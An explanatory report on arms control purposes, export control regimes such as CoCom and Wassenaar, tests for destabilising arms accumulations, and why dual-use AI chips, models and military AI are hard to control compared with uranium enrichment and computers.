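# Arms control aims and the spread of dual-use AI: what export controls and compliance systems can and cannot do

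## What do arms control and export control each try to do?

Through arms control, states agree or coordinate limits on the weapons they hold, transfer or use, to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for. Export controls are laws that forbid firms and people under a government's jurisdiction to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad without a licence. The two have long been linked, because one way to limit the weapons in a region is to stop selling them there. They are linked again in artificial intelligence, where governments, chiefly the United States, now require licences to export the most powerful chips for training and running AI models. People disagree about whether these controls serve the purposes of arms control, partly because they disagree about what those purposes are.

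### The aims of arms control

In the 1950s, people who wanted to restrain weapons mostly spoke of disarmament, the elimination of whole classes of arms. Disarmament efforts did not stop the nuclear arms race. *Arms Control at a Crossroads* (Larsen and Smith, 2024) describes how Western analysts turned instead to partial measures that left the weapons in place and tried to limit their use and effects. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, established the new idea. Michael Krepon quotes its key passage in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) and calls it the most widely used definition in the field. The passage says that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of war if it occurs.

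*Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis, explains how limiting weapons could prevent a war. If each side's missiles can destroy the other's before they leave the ground, whoever fires first gains a great deal. In a crisis, even a peaceful government may then find it rational to attack if it thinks the other side is likely enough to attack first. Its preparations look threatening to the other side, which starts preparing too. Strategists called the absence of this pressure "crisis stability". Governments can promote it by favouring forces that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, and by limiting whatever threatens those forces. Following this logic, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 so that neither could hope to strike first and escape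 retaliation.

As an example of restraint during a war, Jervis points to the Second World War, when the belligerents held back from bombing cities at the start and from using poison gas throughout. Fewer people have championed arms control as a way to save money, but Bernard Brodie, a founder of nuclear strategy, did. Krepon recalls in a note for the Stimson Center that in 1976 Brodie thought a superpower war was already very improbable and doubted that arms control could change the odds much. Brodie liked that the ABM Treaty spared taxpayers an expensive system that worked badly.

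Historians also have doubts about the theory. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) argues that modern wars have usually been caused mainly by political decisions rather than by accidents, surprise attacks or runaway escalation. After the treaties of 1972, both superpowers kept to the agreed numbers of weapons but began a more expensive race to improve their quality, with the United States spending on accuracy, stealth and speed. If Gavin is right, technical limits achieve little until rivals reach some political accommodation, so restricting the supply of chips is unlikely to calm a rivalry on its own.

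Arms control also has a less cooperative tradition. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), ties each purpose of arms control to a belief about why wars start. People who blame the arms industry and its allies in government want disarmament, those who blame particular kinds of weapon want stability, and those who blame aggressive states want advantage. This last group would keep advanced weapons technology from those states and preserve the lead of the powers they trust. The naval treaties between the world wars partly served this aim, since Britain and the United States held Japan to six tons of warship for every ten of their own.

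Larsen and Smith define arms control more narrowly, as presupposing a common interest and some form of cooperation to pursue it, and they treat disarmament that one state forces on another as an exception. A chip control that one state imposes on a rival can count as arms control under Maurer's broad definition, provided the rival really is the more likely aggressor, but not under Larsen and Smith's, because the rival has agreed to nothing. Such cooperation is now scarce. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026).

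### Non-proliferation towards third parties

Arms control in Schelling and Halperin's sense binds rivals who already have a weapon and accept limits on it, whereas non-proliferation tries to keep the weapon from states and groups that do not have it. Non-proliferation seeks their consent but proceeds without it if necessary.

A policy can serve one aim and damage the other. Gavin's main case is West Germany. Washington wanted the West Germans not to build their own bomb, so it promised to defend them with American nuclear weapons. Because the Warsaw Pact had stronger conventional forces in Europe, the promise was believable only if the United States might use nuclear weapons first. That pushed American planners towards weapons that could destroy Soviet forces pre-emptively, which undermine crisis stability. The policy kept West Germany non-nuclear but made the balance between the United States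 and the Soviet Union less stable.

Yet non-proliferation was also something the superpowers could agree on. The Soviet Union feared a German bomb. In Gavin's account of the settlement that took shape by 1963, the United States undertook to keep West Germany non-nuclear and the Soviet Union dropped its demands on West Berlin. The motives were partly peaceful, but strong states also have a self-interested reason to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because a weaker state that has them can limit what a stronger one dares to do. Gavin suggests that the United States and China may today share an interest in controlling both how AI affects the balance of power between them and how far it spreads to others.

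### How an export control works

States have used export controls to promote stability, prevent proliferation, preserve one side's lead, and serve purposes that have little to do with the balance of arms. *Export Control* (Héau, Maletta and Brockmann, 2025) begins with Charlemagne, who in 805 forbade the sale of Frankish swords and coats of mail to the empire's enemies. Britain licensed exports during the Crimean War to keep arms from Russia. After the First World War governments tried to use licensing to prevent wars, and during the Cold War each bloc used it to hold back the other. Governments later added controls to limit the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and since the 2010s they have also controlled phone-interception equipment and intrusion software, partly out of concern for human rights.

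Export control starts with a government's control list, which sets out the items that need a licence. One listed item is triethanolamine, a chemical common in soap and cosmetics that is also a precursor of mustard gas. A manufacturer with a foreign order for it must apply for a licence. Officials then weigh the destination, the security situation in the region, the sensitivity of the item, the credentials of the end user (the final recipient) and the stated end use. They will probably approve a sale to a cosmetics factory with a known output, but may refuse one to a trading company with no visible customers. They must also consider diversion, in which the goods reach the approved buyer, or seem to, and then move on to somebody the licence did not allow.

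Most entries on a control list set technical parameters rather than just naming a chemical, so that only the items with the most militarily useful performance need a licence. But buyers can choose items that fall just below the thresholds. Governments respond with catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted items when a forbidden end use is likely. Either the authorities warn an exporter about a customer, or an exporter who learns of a suspicious end use tells the authorities, who decide whether to demand a licence. Héau and colleagues observe that catch-all controls therefore depend heavily on good intelligence and on exporters who look for suspicious end uses.

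A licence requirement can also cover software and technical knowledge that leave a country by email, through cloud computing, over the phone or in meetings. Such exports are called intangible transfers. Customs officers cannot inspect them at a port, so enforcement depends largely on companies and universities policing themselves.

A state acting alone can seldom achieve much with export controls unless it holds a monopoly, because a customer it refuses can buy from another supplier. States therefore use committees to coordinate their controls.

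### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

The first modern committee was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which ran from 1950 to 31 March 1994. Its 17 members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom was an informal body with no treaty or charter, and its staff of about 30 worked in an annex of the American embassy in Paris, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). It aimed to keep Western technology that could build up military strength away from the Soviet Union, its allies and China. In Maurer's terms, this aim was advantage, and the members knew who the adversary was.

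The end of the Cold War removed CoCom's adversary, but Iraq had raised a new concern by arming itself with the help of foreign suppliers before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Many governments, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, concluded that exporters should watch for such build-ups and share information. CoCom's members began negotiating a successor in November 1993. Negotiations ended in agreement in December 1995 at Wassenaar in the Netherlands, and the new body started work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. It now has 42 members, but China has never joined.

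The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, the *Initial Elements* (1996), commits members to transparency and "greater responsibility" in transfers of conventional arms and dual-use items, "thus preventing destabilising accumulations". A destabilising accumulation is a build-up of weapons that makes conflict or an arms race in a region more likely, though judging when one has occurred is a separate problem. The same text declares that the arrangement targets no state or group of states and will not impede genuine civil trade, which makes it very different from CoCom. A member that wants to use the common lists to hold back a particular rival must do so by national decision, outside the regime's declared purpose.

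According to the Wassenaar Arrangement Secretariat's *Wassenaar Arrangement on Export Controls for Conventional Arms and Dual-Use Goods*, members keep a munitions list with 22 categories of equipment and a dual-use list with more than 1,000 items, under headings that include electronics, computers and information security. Smaller annexes list the items members consider sensitive or very sensitive. Every change needs consensus, so a single member can block it. In 2024, the lack of consensus left controls on quantum computing to national governments.

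The commitments are political. A member promises to put the lists into its own law but breaks no treaty if it fails to. Each state, rather than the regime, decides whether to issue a licence, and one state's denial does not oblige the others to refuse the same customer. The closest the regime comes to discipline is a notification rule. A member that approves a sale essentially identical to one that another member has denied in the past three years should tell all the others, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. The information stays confidential, so a government that undercuts its partners risks little more than embarrassment in front of them.

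Three other supplier regimes work in a similar way: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1974), the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) and the Australia Group (1985), which deals with chemical and biological weapons. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has supported them since 2004 by requiring every state to control materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them. No comparable obligation covers the dual-use electronics on the Wassenaar list.

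### Dual-use items and general-purpose technology

A dual-use item is a good, program or body of technical information with both civilian and military uses. A gas centrifuge for enriching uranium is dual-use, but so few firms have a civilian use for one that a licensing officer can get to know them all. AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning that people use it across most of an economy, as they do electricity or computing. It has military uses, so its components can count as dual-use items, but its civilian users include hospitals, banks, film studios and schools, and their number keeps growing.

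Unlike a centrifuge, which does one thing wherever it is installed, an AI chip can be put to a new use whenever its owner runs a different program. A truthful answer about end use on a licence application can therefore stop being true a week after delivery. Officials also can no longer rely on odd orders as a warning sign, because nearly every large company now has a plausible reason to want AI.

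### What can cross a border in AI

"Exporting AI" can mean several things, and they travel in different ways.

| What moves | What it is | How it crosses a border |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Processors built for training and running AI models | As freight, loose or inside servers; a customer abroad can also rent their computing power over a network while the chips stay where they are |
| Algorithms | The methods and code for building and training a model | In published papers, shared code, email and conversation |
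| Training data | The text, images, recordings and measurements from which a model learns | As files over a network or on a disk |
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained model; whoever holds them can copy and run it | As a download or on a portable drive |
| Access to a running model | Use of a model through a website or a programming interface | As questions sent in and answers sent back, while the weights remain on the owner's servers |
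| Skilled people | Researchers and engineers who know how to make the rest work together | By moving abroad, taking a job with a foreign employer, or teaching and advising from home |

Of the items in the table, only the chips have to travel as cargo, with a serial number and a customs declaration. Everything else can move as an intangible transfer. Some of it is already public, because researchers publish algorithms and several developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

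The inputs can also partly substitute for one another. A laboratory that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them in a third country. If it cannot afford to train a large model, it can start from the weights of a model someone else has trained, and if it lacks those weights, it can still pay to query the model.

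## When does a build-up of weapons become destabilising, and can the test be applied to AI?

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement promise to prevent destabilising accumulations of weapons, but their founding text offers no method for recognising one. In December 1998 they approved a paper to help with this, *Elements for Objective Analysis and Advice Concerning Potentially Destabilising Accumulations*, which they amended in 2004 and 2011. Its 33 lettered entries, most containing several questions, are grouped under six headings. The paper is not binding, gives the questions no fixed order of priority, and sets no threshold beyond which a build-up counts as destabilising.

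### The six headings

Officials begin with the buyer's motives. They compare its purchases with its military doctrine and consider whether it needs the weapons for self-defence or wants prestige, an advantage over a neighbour, or a sample to copy. If an order exceeds what the buyer's own forces could use, the weapons may be meant for somebody else. Motive is hard to establish from outside, because a government that fears an attack may buy much the same equipment as one that plans an attack, and give the same reasons.

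The questions about the regional balance of forces matter most, because they deal directly with how a build-up could lead to war. Officials compare armies by size, equipment, readiness and morale, and ask whether a state has trained and deployed its forces for attack or for defence. They also have to consider how the build-up looks to neighbours, and whether rivals in a crisis would "perceive a need to risk using force first". Jervis described this danger for nuclear missiles, and it also applies to tanks and aircraft.

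Much depends on whether forces in the region could counter the new weapons. A neighbour that cannot shoot down incoming missiles may decide it has to destroy them on the ground rather than wait for an attack. Defensive equipment can also be destabilising, since air defences that protect an army's offensive forces make it safer for that army to attack. Officials also ask whether neighbours would respond by buying similar or offsetting weapons, starting a regional arms race.

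The assessment of political and economic standing covers the state's record of keeping arms control agreements, its openness about military spending and whether its economy can bear the cost. Operational capability concerns what the purchase would do in the field. Replacing worn-out tanks matters less than introducing a capability new to the region, especially one with few countermeasures. Spare parts, ammunition and training determine how long the buyer could fight with the new equipment. A weapon that is harmless alone may become destabilising when combined with other equipment.

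Under the technology heading, officials consider whether a technology would give a state a substantial military advantage, regardless of whether it arrives "by tangible or intangible means" or comes from the state's own laboratories. They also ask whether the state could learn to produce or copy the item. This wording is broad enough to cover software sent over a network, so the heading is the most useful one for AI. The remaining questions, under "other factors", concern danger to the exporter's forces and allies, suspicious methods of purchase, leakage to terrorists (added in 2004) and the security of the buyer's weapons stores.

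These questions are so open that a government can usually find answers to support either approving or refusing a sale, whichever it prefers. Other agreements leave less room for judgement.

### Ceilings, registers and risk tests

In November 1990, as the Cold War was ending, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty that tried to settle the question with numerical limits. Britain later published it as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993). Its stated priority was to eliminate the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensives. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, each group of states could keep up to 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The limits were lower in the middle of the continent, where each side could have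 10,300 tanks in active units.

The negotiators defined each weapon by features that an inspector could check without judging anyone's motives. A tracked vehicle was a battle tank if it weighed at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and had a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn full circle. States also had to report "look-alikes", unarmed or lightly armed vehicles on the same chassis as a troop carrier, although these did not count towards the ceilings. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the parties verified compliance with on-site inspections, observation of the destruction of surplus weapons, and satellites. Political trust still mattered. Russia withdrew in 2023 and the NATO members then suspended their participation, although the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) lists the treaty among those in force.

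The UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly established in 1991, collects data on weapons but sets no limits on them. Each year governments report their transfers of small arms and of seven kinds of major weapon, from battle tanks to missiles. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) estimates that the register captures about 90 per cent of the volume of the world's arms trade. But reporting holdings and purchases from domestic factories is optional, so a state that builds its weapons at home can report every transfer without revealing its build-up.

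The register's categories also lag behind the weapons. A United Nations expert group did not recommend adding armed drones to the combat aircraft category until 2016. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, found that most uncrewed maritime systems still fall outside the categories, even though such systems were used in more than 40 attacks between 2019 and 2024. Some governments prefer the current scope. In a United Nations transcript, Russia's delegation values the register for identifying destabilising accumulations but is sceptical of attempts to widen its scope.

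The test in the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is closer to the Wassenaar questions, but the treaty's parties must act on the answers. Under the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2015), an exporting state first checks whether the export is prohibited outright, for example because of a UN embargo or because the state knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide. If not, it assesses whether the export would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether anyone could use the arms for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. It then considers ways to reduce these risks, and must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains.

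The treaty does not define "overriding", but Control Arms has published guidance on how to interpret it. *Synergies between the Arms Trade Treaty and the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Vestner 2019) recommends bringing Wassenaar's more advanced export control standards into the treaty. The 1998 questions would be a natural candidate, since they would give officials specific things to ask about peace and security. But the treaty covers only eight categories of weapon, their ammunition, and parts in a form that allows someone to assemble the weapon, so AI chips and models are outside it. The treaty has 118 parties, according to the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* record, but SIPRI notes that key suppliers and recipients have still not joined, and that parties submitted 77 per cent of required annual reports for 2019 and 68 per cent for 2024.

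National licensing rules can apply a similar test to dual-use items. The UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists preventing destabilising accumulations as one purpose of British controls. Ministers refuse a licence if they find a "clear risk" that the items would, overall, undermine peace and security, after considering the regional balance of forces and how far the equipment would help the buyer to project force. But officials assess applications case by case, and they received 14,849 for standard individual export licences in 2025. A build-up is the sum of many deals, some with other suppliers, and whatever the state makes at home, so a single application shows only part of it.

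### One state and three acquisitions

Suppose that a state disputes a border province with a neighbour of similar strength, and that within a year it acquires three things. Its army buys 5,000 loitering munitions with software that recognises targets without an operator. UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems* describes such munitions as drones that stay in the air until they strike and are themselves the weapon. A commercial firm fills a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. Someone in the defence ministry downloads an open-weight model that can interpret images and text. An official who assessed each acquisition under the six Wassenaar headings might reach these answers.

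| Heading | Loitering munitions | AI chips | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Doctrine, exercises and deployment give clues | The firm wants revenue; the state may have no plans yet | Too many people download models for a download to reveal a motive |
| Regional balance | Officials can compare numbers and range with the neighbour's air defences | Depends on how much of the computing the army uses | The neighbour can download the same file |
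| State's standing | The cost should appear in the military budget | The cost appears in a company's accounts | There is no cost to find |
| Operational capability | The army can strike many targets at once | None until somebody runs a military program | None until somebody adapts the model to a military task |
| Technology | The state may learn to copy the drone | Large potential advantage, mostly for civilian industry | Arrives by intangible means, and its new owner can alter it |
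| Other factors | Thieves could steal some from a depot | The firm could rent computing power to a forbidden user | Terrorists can download it too |

The test works reasonably well on the munitions. Suppose the neighbour keeps 150 combat aircraft on five airfields and can shoot down 400 drones a day. If the state used its 5,000 munitions evenly over a month, about 170 would arrive each day and the defences could shoot them all down. If it launched them all in one night, 4,600 would get through, or about 30 for every aircraft. Jamming would help the neighbour less than usual, because a drone that recognises its own targets does not need a radio link to an operator. The neighbour's commanders would know this, and in a crisis they would have a reason to bomb the launch sites before the drones took off.

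Recent wars make the example plausible. According to SIPRI, Ukraine smuggled more than 100 attack drones into Russia and used them against several airbases in June 2025. The attack reportedly damaged 41 aircraft, including around a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and forced Russia to disperse the rest. The spread of armed drones has also set off an arms race in countermeasures, which indicates that neighbours would respond to the purchase. An official who knew the munitions' range and the neighbour's defences could fairly conclude that this purchase was destabilising.

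The conclusion might not last, because software determines what the munitions can do. They could arrive able to recognise only tanks near the front, which would suit a defending army, and a later update could enable them to recognise parked aircraft. The neighbour would then have a reason to strike first, but an inspector using the European treaty's definitions would notice no change, because the munitions' number, weight and range would be the same. The exporter would have assessed only the original software and might never learn of the update.

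The chips are harder to assess. Most of the 1998 questions concern conventional weapons, and chips fall mainly under the technology heading. The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text covers them more broadly, since members undertake that transfers of dual-use items will not help to develop military capabilities that undermine stability. But 100,000 chips have no fixed military value that can be compared with a count of tanks. If the army rents 2 per cent of the data centre, it has 2,000 chips, perhaps for training the munitions' recognition software. In an emergency, the government could requisition the other 98,000 from civilian users such as banks and film studios.

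Governments can still count chips, and the United States has capped the volume of some sales to China, but a cap covers civilian and military computing together. A satellite can photograph a data centre, and an inspector could count the chips inside, but neither would show what the chips were doing. A neighbouring state therefore has to guess, and it may guess pessimistically if it also has nuclear weapons to protect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) warns that one side's lead in AI could itself put deterrence at risk, whether the lead came from buying chips or from denying them to a rival.

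The test fails for a different reason with the downloaded model. There is no exporter to apply for a licence and no shipment to count. A thousand copies are no more useful than one unless the state has more chips to run them on, so "accumulation" loses its ordinary meaning. The file also gives the state no advantage over its neighbour, which can download it the same day. The state gains an advantage only if its army trains the model further, for example on secret photographs of the neighbour's aircraft. The improved version would fit on a portable drive, and nobody outside could see that it existed.

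The three acquisitions are most dangerous together. The army could adapt the model on the rented chips and load a compact version onto the munitions, which could then find the neighbour's aircraft. The 1998 paper's question about combinations of equipment covers this kind of problem, and the European ceilings have no equivalent. To answer that question, one office would need to know about all three acquisitions, but only the munitions are certain to come before an arms licensing official.

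### Does military AI make a first strike more tempting?

The published debate on military AI, most of which concerns nuclear-armed states, also centres on whether rivals would feel pressure to strike first. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) distinguishes a narrow meaning of strategic stability, which is close to crisis stability, from a broad one, in which nuclear-armed states do not fight each other at all. AI could improve one and damage the other, for instance by making retaliation more certain but border clashes more frequent.

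The strongest reason to think that military AI is destabilising is that it may help armies find their enemies' hidden forces. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that AI-based intelligence could make it much easier to locate nuclear missiles and submarines, on which retaliation depends. A government that believed, even wrongly, that its rival had found its submarines would have to choose in a crisis between firing its missiles and risking their loss.

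Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect faster military operations to leave leaders less time to correct mistakes or use a hotline. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that this pressure could lead governments to delegate decisions about launching nuclear weapons to AI, although several have given assurances that seem to rule it out. It also relays a warning that, in the Cuban missile crisis, a machine programmed to assume rational opponents might have made errors that American and Soviet officials avoided. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises work by Johnson (2023) on how opaque machine reasoning could interfere with the careful signalling between rivals that stability depends on.

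*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) suggests that uncertainty about AI might make governments more cautious, whereas many of these arguments assume it will push them towards dangerous weapons and doctrines. A general who does not trust a system has good reason to keep it away from nuclear weapons. Such caution is plausible in nuclear command, where an error could be fatal to everyone involved, but less so on the conventional battlefield, where SIPRI reports that armed forces now routinely use AI-assisted targeting, autonomous weapons and drone swarms.

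A bolder defence of military AI is that automation can guarantee retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* describes the argument, which Lowther and McGiffin made in 2019. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave a government so little time to respond that an attacker might hope to destroy its command system before it could order retaliation. If an automated system would retaliate anyway, as the Soviet Union intended with its Dead Hand, the attacker gains nothing by striking first. Better automated warning would also be less likely to miss a real attack. But a machine may retaliate against an attack that never happened, and the more control a government gives up, the less anyone can do to stop it. *AI Arms and Influence* cites experiments by Horowitz and colleagues suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because humans have less control over them. That helps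 deterrence before a crisis, but once a crisis begins, both sides need to be able to back down, and reduced human control makes that harder.

AI may also help governments think through crises before they happen. Nuclear theory draws on a few historical cases and a limited number of war games. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests that AI simulations could test the theory's assumptions across many more scenarios and identify fragile situations. This would help only if leaders believed the simulations and changed their plans.

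The two sides are partly talking about different systems. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists ways in which new technologies can undermine deterrence, including by giving conventional weapons effects that once required nuclear ones, but it acknowledges that rivals may use the same technologies to restore the balance. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* attributes the difficulty to the terms, since there is no single "deterrence" or "military AI". This seems right, and it makes the Wassenaar questions more useful for finished military systems than for their components. A government could use the same data centre to train software that tracks a rival's submarines, which gives the rival a reason to fire early, and software that catches false alarms, which gives everyone a reason to wait.

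## Why have some technologies been controllable and others not?

Governments have kept most countries from enriching uranium for more than sixty years, but they gave up trying to keep strong encryption from foreigners within about a decade of its reaching ordinary computers. American officials worked hard at both, so effort alone does not explain the difference. Political scientists look instead at whether outsiders can see what a technology is being used for, how many other things depend on it, and what a buyer needs besides the item itself.

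### The price of an inspection

Rivals who agree to limit a weapon need some way to catch cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that these agreements are rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also expose other secrets. An inspector who searches a base for forbidden missiles, for example, also learns how to attack the base. Without this problem, agreements ought to be common, because arming is expensive, two states could often settle a dispute on the same terms without it, and a state could remove the fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors look wherever they liked.

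In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. The first state keeps its promise not to arm if it expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. Suppose a secret programme costs 1 unit a year and has a one in ten chance each year of producing a weapon worth 50. The expected gain is 0.1 × 50 − 1, or 4. The state also loses benefits worth 10 if the agreement collapses, which happens if the weapon appears or inspectors find the programme first. For the expected loss to be at least 4, the chance of collapse must be at least 40 per cent a year, so inspectors need at least a one in three chance each year of catching an unfinished programme.

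An arms control agreement needs a minimum level of transparency to work. There is also a maximum, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by complying. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible, however much money both sides would save.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed the weaknesses of its forces. The great powers' most successful agreement in that period covered large warships, which spies could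 monitor without permission.

### Two properties of a technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two properties to explain which technologies make this problem worse. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors have to look harder. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets an inspector will come across. Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapons technologies on both properties and compared the results with the history of negotiations.

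| Military and civilian uses | Role | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Niche | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Treaties, with few obstacles from the technology |
| Hard to tell apart | Niche | Production of nuclear fuel | Agreements with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Widespread | Warships, tanks, aircraft | Agreements that relied on spying or restricted inspections |
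| Hard to tell apart | Widespread | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the bottom row the "dead zone". The only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

Some technologies have become controllable over time. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans wanted extensive inspections. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the first agreements limiting missiles followed.

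Military and civilian uses of satellites became harder to separate over time. Early satellites did few things and were easy to identify. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and businesses depended on satellites. Soviet negotiators asked to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. Three rounds of talks on banning such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

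Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because the evidence of what a system is for lies in its code, which states will not show each other. This argument is persuasive for AI software but less so for chips, since the study left out components such as microprocessors and enabling technologies such as electricity. An exporting government can also refuse a licence without opening its own bases to inspectors. But the exporter still needs to know the end use, and it loses more sales as civilian demand grows.

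The technology narrows the options for control, but governments still have to choose one, and politics affects that choice. Vaynman's later book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, finds that a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

### Owning a technology and using it well

Even when controls fail to stop a technology from spreading, its new owner may not become stronger. Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that adopting a new way of fighting takes money and the ability to change how an armed force recruits, trains and operates, so expensive and disruptive innovations spread slowly.

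Horowitz's standard example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but it was the world's best at fighting with battleships and used aircraft mainly to spot for their guns. The American and Japanese navies used the carrier as a floating airfield and changed naval warfare. No export control protected Britain's lead, and none would have helped, because its rivals gained by organising themselves differently.

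Horowitz applies the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). If armies mostly adapt commercial software, as the US military did to analyse drone video in Project Maven, rivals should be able to copy them fairly quickly. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expects leads to last longer in specialised systems, such as software that helps a commander manage a whole battle, because few civilian products resemble them and the research is secret. Competitors can learn that a problem has a solution just by seeing that a rival's algorithm works.

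Horowitz also suggests that the computing power needed to train the best algorithms could slow the spread of AI. If it stays expensive, AI may favour countries that are already rich. When he wrote the essay, he thought the cost was beginning to fall.

Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that a country's rise to great power status depends more on how quickly it spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy than on inventions in a few leading industries, the explanation many historians give. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts through many industries, helped by a broad supply of mechanical engineers, and became the leading economic power.

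If Ding is right, keeping a rival from the best model for a year achieves little, because the gains come from years of use by ordinary firms. Limiting the total computing power a country can buy might do more, since firms need chips to run AI as well as to train it. But such a limit falls mostly on civilians and is harder to justify as a measure against a military build-up.

### Uranium enrichment

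Natural uranium contains too little of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A gas centrifuge raises the proportion by spinning uranium gas very fast, and a plant needs hundreds or thousands of centrifuges. Western governments began classifying centrifuge research in 1960. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 added inspections of civilian plants, and the main nuclear exporters have coordinated their controls since the 1970s.

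The same nuclear plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb, so an observer cannot judge its purpose from outside. But Coe and Vaynman point out that plants that produce nuclear material are usually few, large, slow and hard to disguise. Turning the material into a weapon is a smaller job that could be done on many military bases and look like tests of ordinary explosives, so inspectors concentrate on the material. According to Vaynman and Volpe, states accept these inspections because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried about industrial espionage in nuclear technology, but not about wider military secrets.

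The controls slowed the spread of uranium enrichment without stopping it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the 1970s and took home centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers. Pakistan was enriching uranium by the early 1980s, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran obtained designs in 1987 but did not announce until 2006 that it had enriched uranium to the level of reactor fuel. Libya bought centrifuge parts and gave them up in 2003 without running a plant. Drawings and parts were not enough, because building rotors that survive a centrifuge's speeds takes practice. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, though treaties, alliances and threats account for much of that.

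### Computers and the rising thresholds

CoCom controlled computer exports throughout the Cold War. The most powerful computers were large, needed specialist maintenance, and came from a few companies, nearly all in the United States and Japan. The Soviet Union smuggled some computers and copied others, including IBM's System/360, but copying kept it years behind. Judged by that gap, the controls worked, although central planning probably also held back Soviet computing.

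After CoCom closed in 1994, the United States kept licensing supercomputer exports by speed, measured in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) lists the military uses that worried Congress, from battlefield management to the simulation of nuclear explosions. It adds that simulation also requires data from real tests, which few countries have. Engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, so faster computers mattered mainly for making weapons smaller and more sophisticated.

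In January 1996 the government set the threshold for civilian customers in countries such as China, Russia and India at 7,000 MTOPS. According to GAO (the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress), a Stanford University study had concluded that controlling slower machines would cost too much and become less effective over time. But ordinary computers kept improving. When President Clinton raised the limit to 12,300 MTOPS in 1999, a desktop with a Pentium III processor ran at about 1,300, and the Arms Control Association reported that Intel expected to sell chips capable of more than 5,000 the following year. Small businesses were about to buy machines with several such processors, and those machines would exceed the earlier limits.

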